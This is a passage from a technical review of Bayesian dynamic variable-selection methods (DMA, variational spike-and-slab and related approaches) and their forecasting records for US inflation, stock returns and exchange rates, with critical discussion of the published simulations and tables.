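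The formula uses the size of the estimated coefficient but not its precision. For the same τ², an estimate of 0.10 has the same inclusion probability whether its standard error is 0.01 or 0.5. Precision still has an indirect effect, because the filter shrinks imprecise estimates more.

The algorithm also departs from a strict mean-field approximation. For a predictor with an inclusion probability of 0.5, it averages the two variances and uses v = 0.5τ². Strict mean-field updating would average the inverse variances instead, giving v = 0.0002τ² and shrinking the predictor's coefficient almost to zero. The shortcut may well help by keeping such predictors in the model during the early passes, but it removes the usual guarantee that every update raises the ELBO.

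The preprint's update for w is worth checking before programming the method. It should use the expected squared change in the coefficient, but when the carry-over factor is 1, the printed expression reduces to the change in the expected square. If the coefficient fell from 2 to 0 and its posterior variance stayed the same, the expression would give −4 instead of 4, and w would then be negative under the default prior.

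### Cost and accuracy in simulations

The step that takes the most computation inverts a p × p matrix at each date during the backward pass, so the work per date and iteration grows roughly with p³. Doubling the number of predictors multiplies this work by eight but squares the number of subsets. For 20 predictors, p³ is 8,000 and 2^p is about one million. For 443, p³ is 87 million and 2^p is about 2 × 10^133. The first figure counts elementary operations and the second counts whole regressions, and the variational algorithm needs many iterations, but with hundreds of predictors the gap is far too large for this to matter.

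DMA has an advantage when a new quarter arrives, because it updates each regression once. The variational algorithm has to process the whole sample again, since its backward pass revises the estimates for every date.

Koop and Korobilis tested their method on 100 simulated datasets for each of nine combinations of T and p. Only four predictors mattered, one at every date and the other three in only part of the sample, with typical coefficients between 1.4 and 2.9 in absolute value. All the predictors were independent of one another. The table compares the method with Rockova and McAlinn's dynamic spike-and-slab process and with a TVP regression estimated by MCMC.

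| Dates (T) | Predictors (p) | Error: variational | Error: dynamic spike-and-slab | Error: MCMC | Seconds: variational | Seconds: dynamic spike-and-slab | Seconds: MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.203 | 0.419 | 7.979 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.536 | 1.915 | 14.628 | 29.9 | 45.8 | 402.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.165 | 1.780 | 17.983 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 841.4 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.019 | 0.147 | 4.613 | 8.3 | 51.1 | 125.2 |
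| 500 | 200 | 0.085 | 1.679 | 18.398 | 83.6 | 220.6 | 2,127.8 |

The error is the squared difference between the estimated and true coefficients, averaged over predictors and dates, then summed over the 100 datasets. With 200 predictors and 200 dates, variational Bayes was 22 times faster than MCMC and 2.4 times faster than the dynamic spike-and-slab process. At these speeds, refitting the model for 118 forecast dates, as many as in Koop and Korobilis's one-quarter inflation test, would take 76 minutes with variational Bayes and 28 hours with MCMC.

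The regression estimated by MCMC had no selection prior, so nothing pulled the coefficients of the 196 irrelevant predictors toward zero. With 200 predictors and 200 dates, estimating every coefficient as zero would have produced an error of about 7, less than half the MCMC figure. Comparing the variational and MCMC errors therefore shows how much selection helps when most predictors are useless, but measuring the accuracy lost to the variational approximation would require running MCMC on the same model with the same priors.

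The dynamic spike-and-slab process is a better comparison because it also selects predictors at each date. Its error was 11 times as large with 200 predictors and 200 dates. Koop and Korobilis tried several of the settings that Rockova and McAlinn suggest, but caution that other priors might do better. This is plausible because the method is so sensitive to its settings.

The simulated data also suit variational selection unusually well because, unlike economic data, they have few true coefficients that are small but nonzero, and no near-duplicate predictors.

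### How the settings affect selection

To choose their priors, Koop and Korobilis first estimated a small regression for inflation in the GDP deflator, with an intercept, two lags of inflation and five principal components. With a prior that kept w near 0.01 and was vague about τ², the estimates for the intercept and first lag were almost identical to those from an ordinary TVP regression. The other coefficients stayed close to zero for much of the sample.

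They then loosened the prior on w. The intercept and first lag moved more, as expected, but the other coefficients surprisingly shrank even closer to zero. The carry-over factor helps explain why. If w rises from 0.01 to 1 while v stays at 1, the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.5, so less of each coefficient is carried from one quarter to the next.

The third prior returned to a small w but favored a larger τ². Coefficients now moved abruptly between zero and nonzero values. Koop and Korobilis chose this version partly because it matched earlier evidence of pockets of predictability, so the short spells of predictability in their estimates add only weak evidence that such pockets exist. They also relied on in-sample estimates to make the choice, so the later forecasts may benefit from some hindsight.

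For forecasting, they changed one setting, $h_0$, with the number of predictors. It sets the typical size of τ², because the algorithm estimates

$$\tau_{jt}^2=\frac{h_0+m_{jt}^2/2}{g_0+1/2}$$

with $g_0=1$. The table shows what their three choices imply for small coefficients. The cutoff is the coefficient with an inclusion probability of 50% when half of the predictors are in, and the last column assumes w = 0.01.

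| Predictors besides the intercept and two lags | $h_0$ | τ² | Cutoff | Carry-over factor when excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 principal components | 1 | 0.67 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 60 principal components | 12 | 8 | 0.086 | 0.07 |
| 443 individual predictors | 100 | 67 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The cutoff rises tenfold, so a coefficient must be much larger to count as relevant in the largest regression. That is reasonable protection against overfitting, but no formula connects $h_0$ to p, so a forecaster with 150 predictors would have to choose $h_0$ by judgment. The cutoff also depends on the units of the data. Measuring a predictor in thousands instead of millions makes its coefficient 1,000 times smaller, which could change whether the method selects it.

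The last column shows that a wider slab also means a wider spike, because the spike's variance is always 0.0001τ². In the regression with 443 predictors, an excluded predictor keeps about 40% of its coefficient from one quarter to the next, and the data can still move the coefficient away from zero. The method then resembles continuous shrinkage more than the removal of predictors. Koop and Korobilis consider this flexibility desirable, since many economic predictors may each contribute a little.

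### Making inclusion persistent

Koop and Korobilis's prior does not directly link a predictor's inclusion in one quarter to its inclusion in the next. If the inclusion probability is one-half, the prior chance that a predictor stays in the regression for 20 consecutive quarters is about one in a million. The estimated inclusion indicators are much steadier than this prior implies because the coefficients are persistent. But a coefficient close to the cutoff can still cross it repeatedly, so the predictor appears to enter and leave the regression.

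Bernardi, Bianchi and Bianco (2023), in *Dynamic variable selection in high-dimensional predictive regressions*, make the inclusion probability itself persistent. (They published the method in 2026 as *Scalable variational Bayes inference for dynamic variable selection*.) Their model is

$$\beta_{jt}=s_{jt}\,b_{jt},\qquad \Pr(s_{jt}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\omega_{jt}}}$$

Both $b_{jt}$ and the log odds of inclusion, $\omega_{jt}$, follow random walks. When a predictor is excluded, its coefficient is exactly zero, but $b_{jt}$ continues to evolve. The predictor can therefore have a large effect as soon as it is included again.

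The update for the indicator also works differently. Let $e_{jt}$ be the part of $y_t$ that the other predictors leave unexplained, let $x_{jt}$ be the value of predictor j used to forecast $y_t$, and treat the error variance $\sigma_t^2$ as known for simplicity. The new log odds of inclusion are

$$E[\omega_{jt}]-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(x_{jt}^2E[b_{jt}^2]-2x_{jt}E[b_{jt}]\,e_{jt}\right)$$

The second term measures how much the predictor improves the fit at date t. Suppose the predictor and error variance both equal 1, and $b_{jt}$ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05, so $E[b_{jt}^2]$ is 0.30. Starting from even odds, the inclusion probability rises to 56% if the unexplained part is 0.8 and falls to 37% if it is −0.8. One quarter provides little evidence, but the random walk in the log odds allows evidence from neighboring quarters to accumulate. Unlike Koop and Korobilis's formula, this formula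 directly penalizes an imprecise coefficient, through $E[b_{jt}^2]$.

The variance of the shocks to $\omega_{jt}$ determines how much neighboring quarters matter. Bernardi and colleagues set its prior mean to 5, which is quite loose, since a shock of one standard deviation would raise an inclusion probability from 50% to 90% in a single quarter. A prior mean of 1 gave similar results in their simulations, and 10 was slightly worse. With noisy data, the estimated probabilities can still be erratic, so they also offer a version that fits a smooth curve through them.

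Another difference is that Koop and Korobilis keep the joint distribution of all the coefficients at each date, whereas Bernardi and colleagues' approximation treats the coefficients of different predictors as independent and keeps the joint distribution of each coefficient's path over time. This replaces the large matrix at every date with a simple one for each predictor, which directly links each date only to its neighbors. But the approximation then understates uncertainty about the coefficients of correlated predictors, as in the two-coefficient example.

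### Dropping predictors during estimation

Bernardi and colleagues prove that if a predictor's inclusion probability is close to zero at every date, and the uncertainty about its log odds is not shrinking between iterations, then its log odds fall with each further iteration. The probability therefore stays near zero, so the algorithm can drop the predictor from later iterations.

Intuitively, once a predictor is almost excluded, the data barely affect $b_{jt}$, so its distribution returns to the wide prior. That raises $E[b_{jt}^2]$, which makes the predictor less likely to be included in the next iteration.

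This feedback makes the algorithm fast but could also leave it at a poor solution. The theorem shows that an excluded predictor stays excluded, but not that excluding it was correct. Variational algorithms can stop at a local optimum, and a useful predictor that looks poor in the early iterations might never return. An MCMC sampler for the same model can't save time by dropping predictors permanently, because a later draw can always bring one back.

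In their main simulations, Bernardi and colleagues used 200 dates and 50, 100 or 200 predictors. One predictor mattered throughout, four entered or left at various dates, two mattered for only about 20 dates, and the rest never mattered. They judged selection by the F1-score, which is high only if a method finds most of the relevant predictors and selects few irrelevant ones.

When predictors entered or left the regression, their method selected more accurately than the methods of Koop and Korobilis and of Rockova and McAlinn. It had an even larger advantage over methods with constant coefficients refitted on a moving window of 100 dates. The smoothed version of the new method did best for the predictors with the shortest spells, for which two of the window methods had median F1-scores of only about 0.25. Nearly all the methods correctly excluded predictors that never mattered, although Koop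 and Korobilis's did less well with 50 candidates.

With 200 predictors, the new method was almost three times as fast as Koop and Korobilis's and four times as fast as Rockova and McAlinn's. Its advantage grew with the number of irrelevant predictors, because it could drop more of them as it ran.

These results are encouraging, but Bernardi and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods, just as Koop and Korobilis did in their comparison. For the dynamic spike-and-slab process, the largest value of Θ that Bernardi and colleagues tried was 0.9, while Koop and Korobilis used 0.92 and Rockova and McAlinn used 0.98 for inflation. The main simulations also used independent predictors. In additional tests with correlated predictors, selection remained reasonably accurate until the correlations became extremely high, as between near-duplicates.

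### How close the approximation comes

Bernardi and colleagues also compared variational Bayes with MCMC on the same model under the same priors, which Koop and Korobilis's simulations did not do. They simulated 100 datasets, each with 100 dates and three predictors, of which one was always in the model, one was always out and one switched. They measured accuracy by how much the two posterior densities overlapped, with 100% meaning they were identical. For comparison, two normal densities with the same mean overlap by about 80% if one has a standard deviation a third smaller than the other.

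The overlap was around 80% for the predictor that was always in the model and 75% for the one that was always out. For the switching predictor, the approximation was close while the predictor was clearly in the model and worse while it was out. Variational Bayes tended to understate uncertainty, putting almost all the probability on a coefficient of zero when MCMC gave other values some probability. In one timing comparison, variational Bayes took 4.2 seconds and 20,000 MCMC draws took 71.5 seconds.

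An inclusion probability of 1% from such an algorithm may therefore overstate the evidence against a predictor. Bernardi and colleagues argue that using only three predictors has little effect on the validity of the test. Their argument is less convincing for a method that ignores posterior correlations between predictors, because these correlations matter more in a long list of similar series than among three independent ones.

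*Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations* (October 2026) also checks the accuracy of several mean-field approximations against 60,000 MCMC draws in four TVP regressions. It does not directly test either selection method, because it uses constant error variances and a prior that does not switch predictors on and off.

| Data | Coefficients per date | Dates | Variational Bayes, seconds | MCMC, seconds |
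|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 6 | 200 | 0.1–1.0 | 34.3 |
| US inflation, small model | 4 | 250 | 0.2–0.6 | 27.2 |
| US inflation, large model | 18 | 220 | 0.5–10.7 | 125.6 |
| Euro-area inflation | 37 | 190 | 33.3–49.8 | 444.7 |

Some of the approximations work with the coefficients (the centered form), and others work with standardized deviations from a baseline (the noncentered form). With MCMC, this choice affects only the sampler's efficiency, but with variational Bayes it also affects the answer, because the approximation ignores different dependencies in each form.

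In the simulated data, the noncentered form understated the uncertainty about the baselines of the coefficients that drifted most. The centered form overstated the drift of coefficients that were constant or nearly so. Both dynamic selection methods use the centered form, so they may also overstate this drift. Koop and Korobilis's strong prior on w should limit the overstatement, but it also leaves the data little influence on the estimates of how fast coefficients drift.

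Choosing the better form for each coefficient generally helped, and a more flexible version, which shifts each coefficient by only part of its baseline, often did better still. In an extreme example, the baseline of the intercept in the euro-area regression, the overlap with MCMC was 5% in the noncentered form, 57% in the centered form, 61% when the algorithm chose a form for each coefficient, and 91% in the flexible version. The last two both used the centered scale for the intercept, but the flexible version also reduced the dependence between the baseline and the coefficient path, so assuming independence introduced less error.

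A higher ELBO did not always mean a better approximation to each coefficient. In the larger US inflation model, the noncentered form had an ELBO of −1,956.5, compared with −1,997.4 for the centered form. But the centered form was closest to MCMC for the baselines and worst for the drift variances. The ELBO measures the fit to the whole posterior distribution, so an approximation can fit well overall but poorly for the quantity that interests the forecaster.

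The difference also affected the economic interpretation. In that model, most coefficients appeared constant with the noncentered form, while MCMC, the centered form and the flexible version showed more change over time.

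## What the forecast comparisons show

Koop and Korobilis (2009) tested DMA on US inflation with 14 candidate predictors, and Koop and Korobilis (2018) tested variational selection with 443. Both studies also include models that lack one feature, such as predictors or changing coefficients, so we can estimate what each feature contributes.

### Inflation with 14 predictors

In the first study, Koop and Korobilis forecast inflation from 1970 to 2008, measured by two price indexes. The GDP deflator covers everything the economy produces, and the PCE deflator covers consumer spending. Statistical agencies revise many economic series, so Koop and Korobilis based each forecast only on the figures available at the time. They then compared the forecasts with the final, revised inflation figures.

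The table shows the mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) for the GDP deflator. The rolling regression has constant coefficients and uses only the latest 40 quarters. Stock and Watson's model uses no predictors and splits inflation into a changing trend and noise.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, λ = α = 0.99 | 14.60 | 18.60 | 25.42 |
| DMS, λ = α = 0.95 | 13.80 | 15.24 | 22.09 |
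| BMA by MCMC | 14.35 | 20.25 | 23.98 |
| Rolling regression, all predictors | 16.65 | 18.68 | 23.63 |
| Stock and Watson's model | 17.20 | 24.01 | 32.19 |
| TVP regression, no predictors | 16.65 | 24.55 | 37.53 |
| TVP regression, all predictors | 28.05 | 31.45 | 42.11 |
| Random walk | 19.00 | 28.96 | 53.30 |

The study calls these figures means, but they appear to be sums over about 155 quarters. For DMA one quarter ahead, it reports a mean absolute error of 38.68 and a mean squared error of 14.60. These can't both be means, because a mean squared error is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. If 14.60 is a sum, the typical error is 0.31 percentage points per quarter, or about 1.2 points at an annual rate. The ratios between methods are the same either way.

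DMA improves most clearly on the TVP regression with all the predictors, whose error one quarter ahead was almost twice as large. Both use the same filter and λ, so the difference comes from averaging over smaller regressions. This is strong evidence that a forecaster who lets coefficients drift needs some way to limit the predictors.

The advantage over methods with constant coefficients is much smaller. DMA with factors of 0.99 was slightly less accurate than BMA by MCMC one quarter ahead, and eight quarters ahead it was less accurate than both BMA and the rolling regression. It did better on the PCE deflator, where its one-quarter error was 16% below that of BMA by MCMC and 40% below the rolling regression's. But eight quarters ahead, the rolling regression's error was lower by 5%.

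### Changing weights and changing coefficients

Koop and Korobilis also ran DMA with one or both kinds of forgetting switched off, keeping everything else the same.

| What changes | GDP deflator, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | PCE deflator, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (α = λ = 1) | 15.60 | 20.20 | 29.99 | 17.04 | 28.20 | 35.74 |
| Weights (α = 0.99, λ = 1) | 14.64 | 19.24 | 26.72 | 15.71 | 25.98 | 31.28 |
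| Both (α = λ = 0.99) | 14.60 | 18.60 | 25.42 | 16.14 | 25.22 | 29.84 |

Letting the weights change reduced the error by 5% to 12% in all six cases. Letting the coefficients drift as well made little difference one quarter ahead but reduced the error by 3% to 5% at the longer horizons. The UK forecasts described earlier showed a similar pattern.

The first row is also a form of BMA, but its error for the GDP deflator eight quarters ahead is 25% higher than that of BMA by MCMC. The two versions have different priors on the coefficients and treat the error variance differently. These choices mattered more at that horizon than both kinds of forgetting combined, so a comparison between BMA and DMA can depend heavily on which version of BMA the researcher chose.

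### How much depends on the forgetting factors

DMS with factors of 0.95 looks like the winner in the main comparison, but a forecaster in 1970 would not have known to choose it. Koop and Korobilis repeated the exercise with other combinations, with these results for the GDP deflator:

| α | λ | DMA, 1 quarter | DMS, 1 quarter | DMA, 4 quarters | DMS, 4 quarters | DMA, 8 quarters | DMS, 8 quarters |
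|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 14.60 | 15.78 | 18.60 | 19.97 | 25.42 | 26.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 15.04 | 16.06 | 17.23 | 18.11 | 22.65 | 24.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 14.37 | 12.81 | 17.89 | 16.40 | 23.49 | 21.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 14.96 | 13.80 | 17.06 | 15.24 | 21.38 | 22.09 |

They describe the results as highly robust. That is fair for DMA one quarter ahead, where the worst combination's error is only 5% above the best one's. It is less convincing for DMS, where the gap is 25%, or for DMA eight quarters ahead, where it is 19%. Their benchmark of 0.99 for both factors, the value used for the rolling mill, was the worst of the four combinations at both longer horizons.

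The rolling regression had an error of 23.63 eight quarters ahead, and five of the eight versions of DMA and DMS had smaller errors. Its 40-quarter window is also a choice, between the effective windows of 20 quarters for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Some of the advantage of λ = 0.95 at long horizons may therefore come simply from discarding old data faster.

A low α helped DMS more than DMA. With thousands of regressions, flattening the model probabilities at α = 0.95 moves a lot of weight to poor models, which affects DMA's average. Flattening does not change which model ranks first, so DMS benefits from forgetting old forecasts without this drawback.

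A later test suggests that DMS at 0.95 succeeded partly by luck. Prüser (2018), in *Adaptive learning from model space*, forecast PCE inflation from 1992 to 2016 with 13 similar predictors. He tried fixing the forgetting factors at 0.95 or 0.99, and also let the data choose between these values for each factor. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Forgetting factors | DMA, 1 quarter | DMS, 1 quarter | DMA, 1 year | DMS, 1 year |
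|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| Both 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| Chosen from the data | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Here, DMS at 0.95 was worse than DMA at both horizons, the reverse of the earlier result for PCE inflation. Faster forgetting again improved DMA's forecasts a year ahead. Choosing the forgetting factors from the data came within 2% of the best fixed setting for DMA at that horizon and did best one quarter ahead. This is good support for using a grid, which removes the need to guess the factors, although Prüser's grid covers only two values for each.

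### Density scores and the Federal Reserve's forecasts

DMS has an even larger advantage in the 14-predictor test when forecasts are compared by predictive likelihood. The table shows the sum of log predictive likelihoods for the GDP deflator, and higher (less negative) values are better.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMS, λ = α = 0.95 | −37.0 | −47.0 | −63.2 |
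| DMA, λ = α = 0.99 | −45.6 | −64.4 | −86.8 |
| DMA, λ = α = 0.95 | −59.0 | −69.7 | −84.9 |
| Stock and Watson's model | −49.9 | −72.3 | −91.4 |
| TVP regression, no predictors | −53.7 | −73.4 | −98.7 |
| BMA by MCMC | −57.6 | −77.0 | −99.4 |

One quarter ahead, DMS at 0.95 scores 22 points higher than DMA at 0.95. Over 155 quarters, this means DMS gave the outcome a density about 15% higher in a typical quarter. DMA at 0.95 had the lowest density score in the table at that horizon, even though its point forecasts were good. Its densities were probably too wide, because a low λ makes each regression's coefficients more uncertain and a low α gives weight to many regressions that disagree. A central bank that publishes probability ranges for inflation would therefore want to check density scores before choosing 0.95 for DMA.

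Koop and Korobilis also compared DMA with the Greenbook forecasts, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers. These were available to researchers only up to the end of 2003. The table shows mean absolute errors for the GDP deflator relative to a random walk.

| Forecast | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| DMA, λ = α = 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
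| DMA, λ = α = 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

DMA beat the staff one quarter ahead with either setting. A year ahead, it needed factors of 0.95 to match them.

This would be an impressive result, since the staff use judgment and much more information than 14 series contain. But the numbers are hard to reconcile with the main results. One quarter ahead, DMA at 0.99 had an absolute error 20% below the random walk's here, but only 5% below it in the main results. A year ahead, its error was 6% below the random walk's here and 19% below it in the main results. The samples differ by only a few years, which seems too little to explain such large gaps.

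### Inflation with 443 predictors

The second inflation study covers 1960 to 2018, with forecasts starting in 1989. It uses a single dataset instead of reconstructing what forecasters knew at each date. The table gives MSFEs for the GDP deflator relative to an AR(2) with constant coefficients, so values below 1 are improvements on that benchmark. The elastic net is a constant-coefficient regression that penalizes large coefficients and drops many predictors.

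| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVP regression, no predictors | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| DMA, 5 factors | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Variational selection, 5 factors | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Variational selection, 60 factors | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Variational selection, 443 predictors | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
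| Elastic net, 443 predictors | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

Variational selection with all the predictors did best at the two longer horizons, and DMA did best at the two shorter ones. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the predictor set, because DMA used only five principal components, or 32 regressions. Koop and Korobilis (2018) could not run DMA on the larger sets.

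The fair comparison is between DMA and variational selection when both use the same five factors. For the GDP deflator, DMA was better at every horizon except eight quarters. For the PCE deflator, variational selection was better at all four horizons. When the results for the consumer price index (CPI) and core CPI, which excludes food and energy, are included, each method won eight of the 16 comparisons. These results favor neither method for a short list of predictors, so the case for variational selection rests on its ability to use a long list.

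Variational selection forecast more accurately with a longer list of predictors. For the GDP deflator eight quarters ahead, its relative error fell from 0.83 with five factors to 0.62 with all 443 predictors. For core CPI, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43. But the prior also changed with the number of predictors, so some of the improvement may come from the prior settings. The study did not test DMA on a short list of individual series, like the 14 in the earlier study, so we can't tell whether DMA would have matched variational selection.

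### How much comes from drift alone

The TVP regression without predictors shows how much a forecaster can gain by letting only the intercept, the effects of past inflation and the error variance change over time. The table compares it with variational selection using all 443 predictors. The last column divides the TVP regression's gain over the AR(2) by the gain from variational selection.

| Inflation measure | Horizon | No predictors | 443 predictors | Share of the gain without predictors |
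|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator | 4 quarters | 0.99 | 0.71 | 3% |
| PCE deflator | 4 quarters | 0.81 | 0.62 | 50% |
| CPI | 4 quarters | 0.73 | 0.64 | 75% |
| Core CPI | 4 quarters | 0.79 | 0.60 | 53% |
| GDP deflator | 8 quarters | 0.83 | 0.62 | 45% |
| PCE deflator | 8 quarters | 0.57 | 0.51 | 88% |
| CPI | 8 quarters | 0.57 | 0.50 | 86% |
| Core CPI | 8 quarters | 0.48 | 0.43 | 91% |

Two years ahead, drift alone achieves most of the improvement for three of the four measures. This is probably because the AR(2) estimates one average level of inflation from data that include the high inflation of the 1970s, which makes its long-horizon forecasts too high in the calmer decades that followed. A drifting intercept can follow the trend down. The predictors matter much more for the GDP deflator and at a horizon of one year.

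The gain from adding predictors depends on whether the coefficients can drift. With constant coefficients, adding predictors often made long-horizon forecasts worse; the elastic net, for example, had a relative error of 1.39. Koop and Korobilis interpret this as a sign that predictors work only for short periods. At one quarter, however, the elastic net had the lowest errors of any method for the PCE deflator (0.73) and the CPI (0.84). At that horizon, the extra uncertainty from letting coefficients change apparently outweighs the benefit.

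DMA with five factors forecast all four measures less accurately two years ahead than the model without predictors. In the earlier 14-predictor study, DMA had easily beaten such a model. But that study fixed the model's λ at 0.99, whereas the later one estimated the amount of drift by MCMC. The first study's benchmark may have allowed too little drift, making DMA look better by comparison.

Neither study reports formal tests of whether these differences could be due to chance. This matters mainly at the longest horizon, because the years from 1989 to 2018 contain only about 15 separate two-year periods. The priors for variational selection were also based partly on the whole sample.

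### The inflation surge

Bernardi and colleagues tested their version of variational selection on data through mid-2022, which include the pandemic and most of the rise in inflation that followed, but not its later fall. They used 229 predictors to forecast the same four measures of inflation from 1997 onward. Their main benchmark was Stock and Watson's model.

Bernardi and colleagues' method had lower squared errors than the benchmark, Stock and Watson's model, at most horizons and for most measures. Every other method that selected among the predictors did worse than the benchmark, including Koop and Korobilis's variational method, which had performed best in their own study. That study did not include Stock and Watson's model, and Bernardi and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods themselves, so the variational method's weaker result may reflect either a tougher benchmark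 or less suitable settings.

Bernardi and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the difference between two methods' errors is larger than chance would explain. One and two quarters ahead, their method was significantly better than the other selection methods but not significantly different from Stock and Watson's model or the TVP regression without predictors. In density forecasts, the TVP regression without predictors was hard to beat, especially at short horizons. The predictors may therefore be more useful for explaining inflation than for forecasting it.

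These results cover 1997 to 2022, and a few quarters of the surge could strongly affect them. A single error of 4 percentage points adds as much to the total squared error as 64 errors of half a point. Without separate results for 2021 and 2022, it is unclear whether the method adapted well to the surge or its advantage came from the quieter years before.

The test did not include DMA, but the forgetting factors give some idea of how quickly it could have reacted. In a long sample, the six quarters from the start of 2021 to mid-2022 would have about 6% of the total weight in the coefficient estimates at λ = 0.99 and 26% at λ = 0.95. The same percentages apply to α and the record of past forecasts. DMA with the usual 0.99 would thus have relied mostly on relationships from the decades of low inflation, unless the forecast errors during the surge were large enough to change the models' ranking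 on their own.

### Stock returns

Forecasting stock returns is harder because any predictable part is small compared with the noise. The usual benchmark is the historical average return. In *Predictive regressions with time-varying coefficients*, Dangl and Halling (2012) found that an investor using their method to forecast monthly S&P 500 returns would have gained the equivalent of 1.8% to 5.8% a year over one using that average, depending on the period. They also found that models with changing coefficients beat those with constant ones. Their method uses a grid of values for λ but keeps α = 1.

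Beckmann and Schüssler added changing weights and a changing error variance, and were less optimistic about the predictors. They combined 36,864 regressions, using 12 candidate predictors and a grid of values for each discount factor, and evaluated the forecasts from 1947 to 2012. Allowing the variance to change greatly improved the density forecasts, but the predictors then gave no further improvement in density accuracy over the historical average for the period as a whole.

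The best point forecasts came from a much simpler method, an equal-weighted average of 12 regressions with one predictor each and constant coefficients. Its MSFE was lower than that of any of the 36,864 individual regressions. The method works partly by shrinkage, since averaging reduces each predictor's estimated effect to one-twelfth of its size. When the signal is this weak, trying to learn which predictors should get more weight can make forecasts less accurate.

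The data also gave little support to coefficients that change quickly. The weight on λ = 0.95 quickly fell to zero. A value of 0.99 had the most support until the mid-1990s, and constant coefficients had the most for most of the time after that. Investors' gains from the flexible methods came largely from a few unusual years, so the average gain may be a poor guide to a normal year.

Bernardi and colleagues had more success with a different kind of predictor, the past returns of 149 portfolios, each of which buys stocks with one characteristic and sells stocks with the opposite one. They forecast the market's return a month ahead from 1991 to 2021. Their method had a lower MSFE than the historical average, and it was the only one with better density forecasts than the historical average. It relied on very few of the portfolios, mainly one based on extreme daily returns and one based on how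 often investors trade a stock. An equal-weighted average of single-predictor forecasts only matched the historical average in this test.

### Exchange rates

Prüser forecast the exchange rates of five currencies against the dollar, using monthly data from 1975 to 2017. The four predictors came from economic theory: the difference between the two countries' interest rates, the deviation of the exchange rate from relative price levels, a measure based on inflation and output, and another based on money supply and output.

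He compared DMA with a new version in which the regressions share their coefficient estimates. After each update, the method averages the coefficients over all the regressions, using the model weights and counting an excluded predictor's coefficient as zero. The result becomes the starting point for every regression in the next period:

$$\bar m_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{t|t,k}\,m_t^{(k)},\qquad \bar\Sigma_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{t|t,k}\left[\Sigma_t^{(k)}+\big(m_t^{(k)}-\bar m_t\big)\big(m_t^{(k)}-\bar m_t\big)'\right]$$

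Suppose one regression includes a predictor with a coefficient of −0.4 and has a weight of 0.3, and another excludes it and has a weight of 0.7. The shared coefficient is −0.12, so the regression that includes the predictor starts the next period with a much smaller effect. If that regression's own variance for the coefficient is 0.01, the shared variance is 0.037, mainly because the two regressions' coefficients differ. The method shrinks the coefficients of predictors that have little weight, but the larger variance allows them to grow again.

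The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points for four of the currencies, along with a rough benchmark of √12 times DMA's one-month error. A forecast of no change would have a 12-month error of about that size if monthly changes were independent and about as large as DMA's one-month errors.

| Currency | DMA, 1 month | Shared coefficients, 1 month | Rough no-change error, 12 months | DMA, 12 months | Shared coefficients, 12 months |
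|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 2.12 | 2.04 | 7.3 | 11.69 | 7.13 |
| Danish krone | 3.17 | 3.10 | 11.0 | 21.21 | 12.39 |
| British pound | 2.99 | 2.97 | 10.4 | 15.63 | 11.06 |
| Swedish krona | 3.23 | 3.21 | 11.2 | 17.90 | 13.48 |

(The published 12-month figures for the Japanese yen contain an impossible value, a root mean squared error smaller than the mean absolute error, so the table omits that currency.)

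Sharing coefficients cut DMA's 12-month errors by a statistically significant 25% to 42%. The study has no random-walk benchmark, but the rough calculation suggests that DMA would have been much less accurate than a forecast of no change. Even with shared coefficients, only the Canadian dollar's error is below that of the no-change forecast. The improvement over DMA therefore doesn't show that either method can predict exchange rates.

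With forgetting factors chosen from the data, sharing also reduced the year-ahead error for US inflation from 1.10 to 1.00 percentage points, but it made almost no difference one quarter ahead.

### Do changing inclusion probabilities show real change?

DMA's inclusion probabilities for US inflation changed a great deal over time. Seven of the 14 predictors had a probability above one-half at some date, for at least one forecast horizon and inflation measure. Housing starts mattered more at the longer horizons than one quarter ahead. Unemployment, the traditional Phillips curve variable, was unimportant one quarter ahead but had some influence at longer horizons, mainly early in the sample.

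Such changes can arise even if nothing real has changed. Take two regressions, one with a certain predictor and one without it, that forecast equally well on average. Suppose their forecasts differ each quarter by one-fifth of the error's standard deviation, in a random direction. The log ratio of their predictive likelihoods then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. DMA adds up these log ratios with weights 1, α, α² and so on, so the log odds between the regressions have a long-run standard deviation of

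$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}$$

The table shows the range of inclusion probabilities within one standard deviation. The probability would fall outside this range by chance alone about a third of the time.

| α | Standard deviation of the log odds | Range of inclusion probabilities | Time for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 35% to 65% | 14 quarters |
| 0.99 | 1.42 | 19% to 81% | 69 quarters |
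| 1 (after 156 quarters) | 2.50 | 8% to 92% | never |

A higher α makes these random swings larger and slower. At 0.99, a useless predictor could appear important for a decade or more, and a reader might mistake that period for an economic era. The weights also fluctuated in the simulation based on the rolling mill, even when the correct model never changed.

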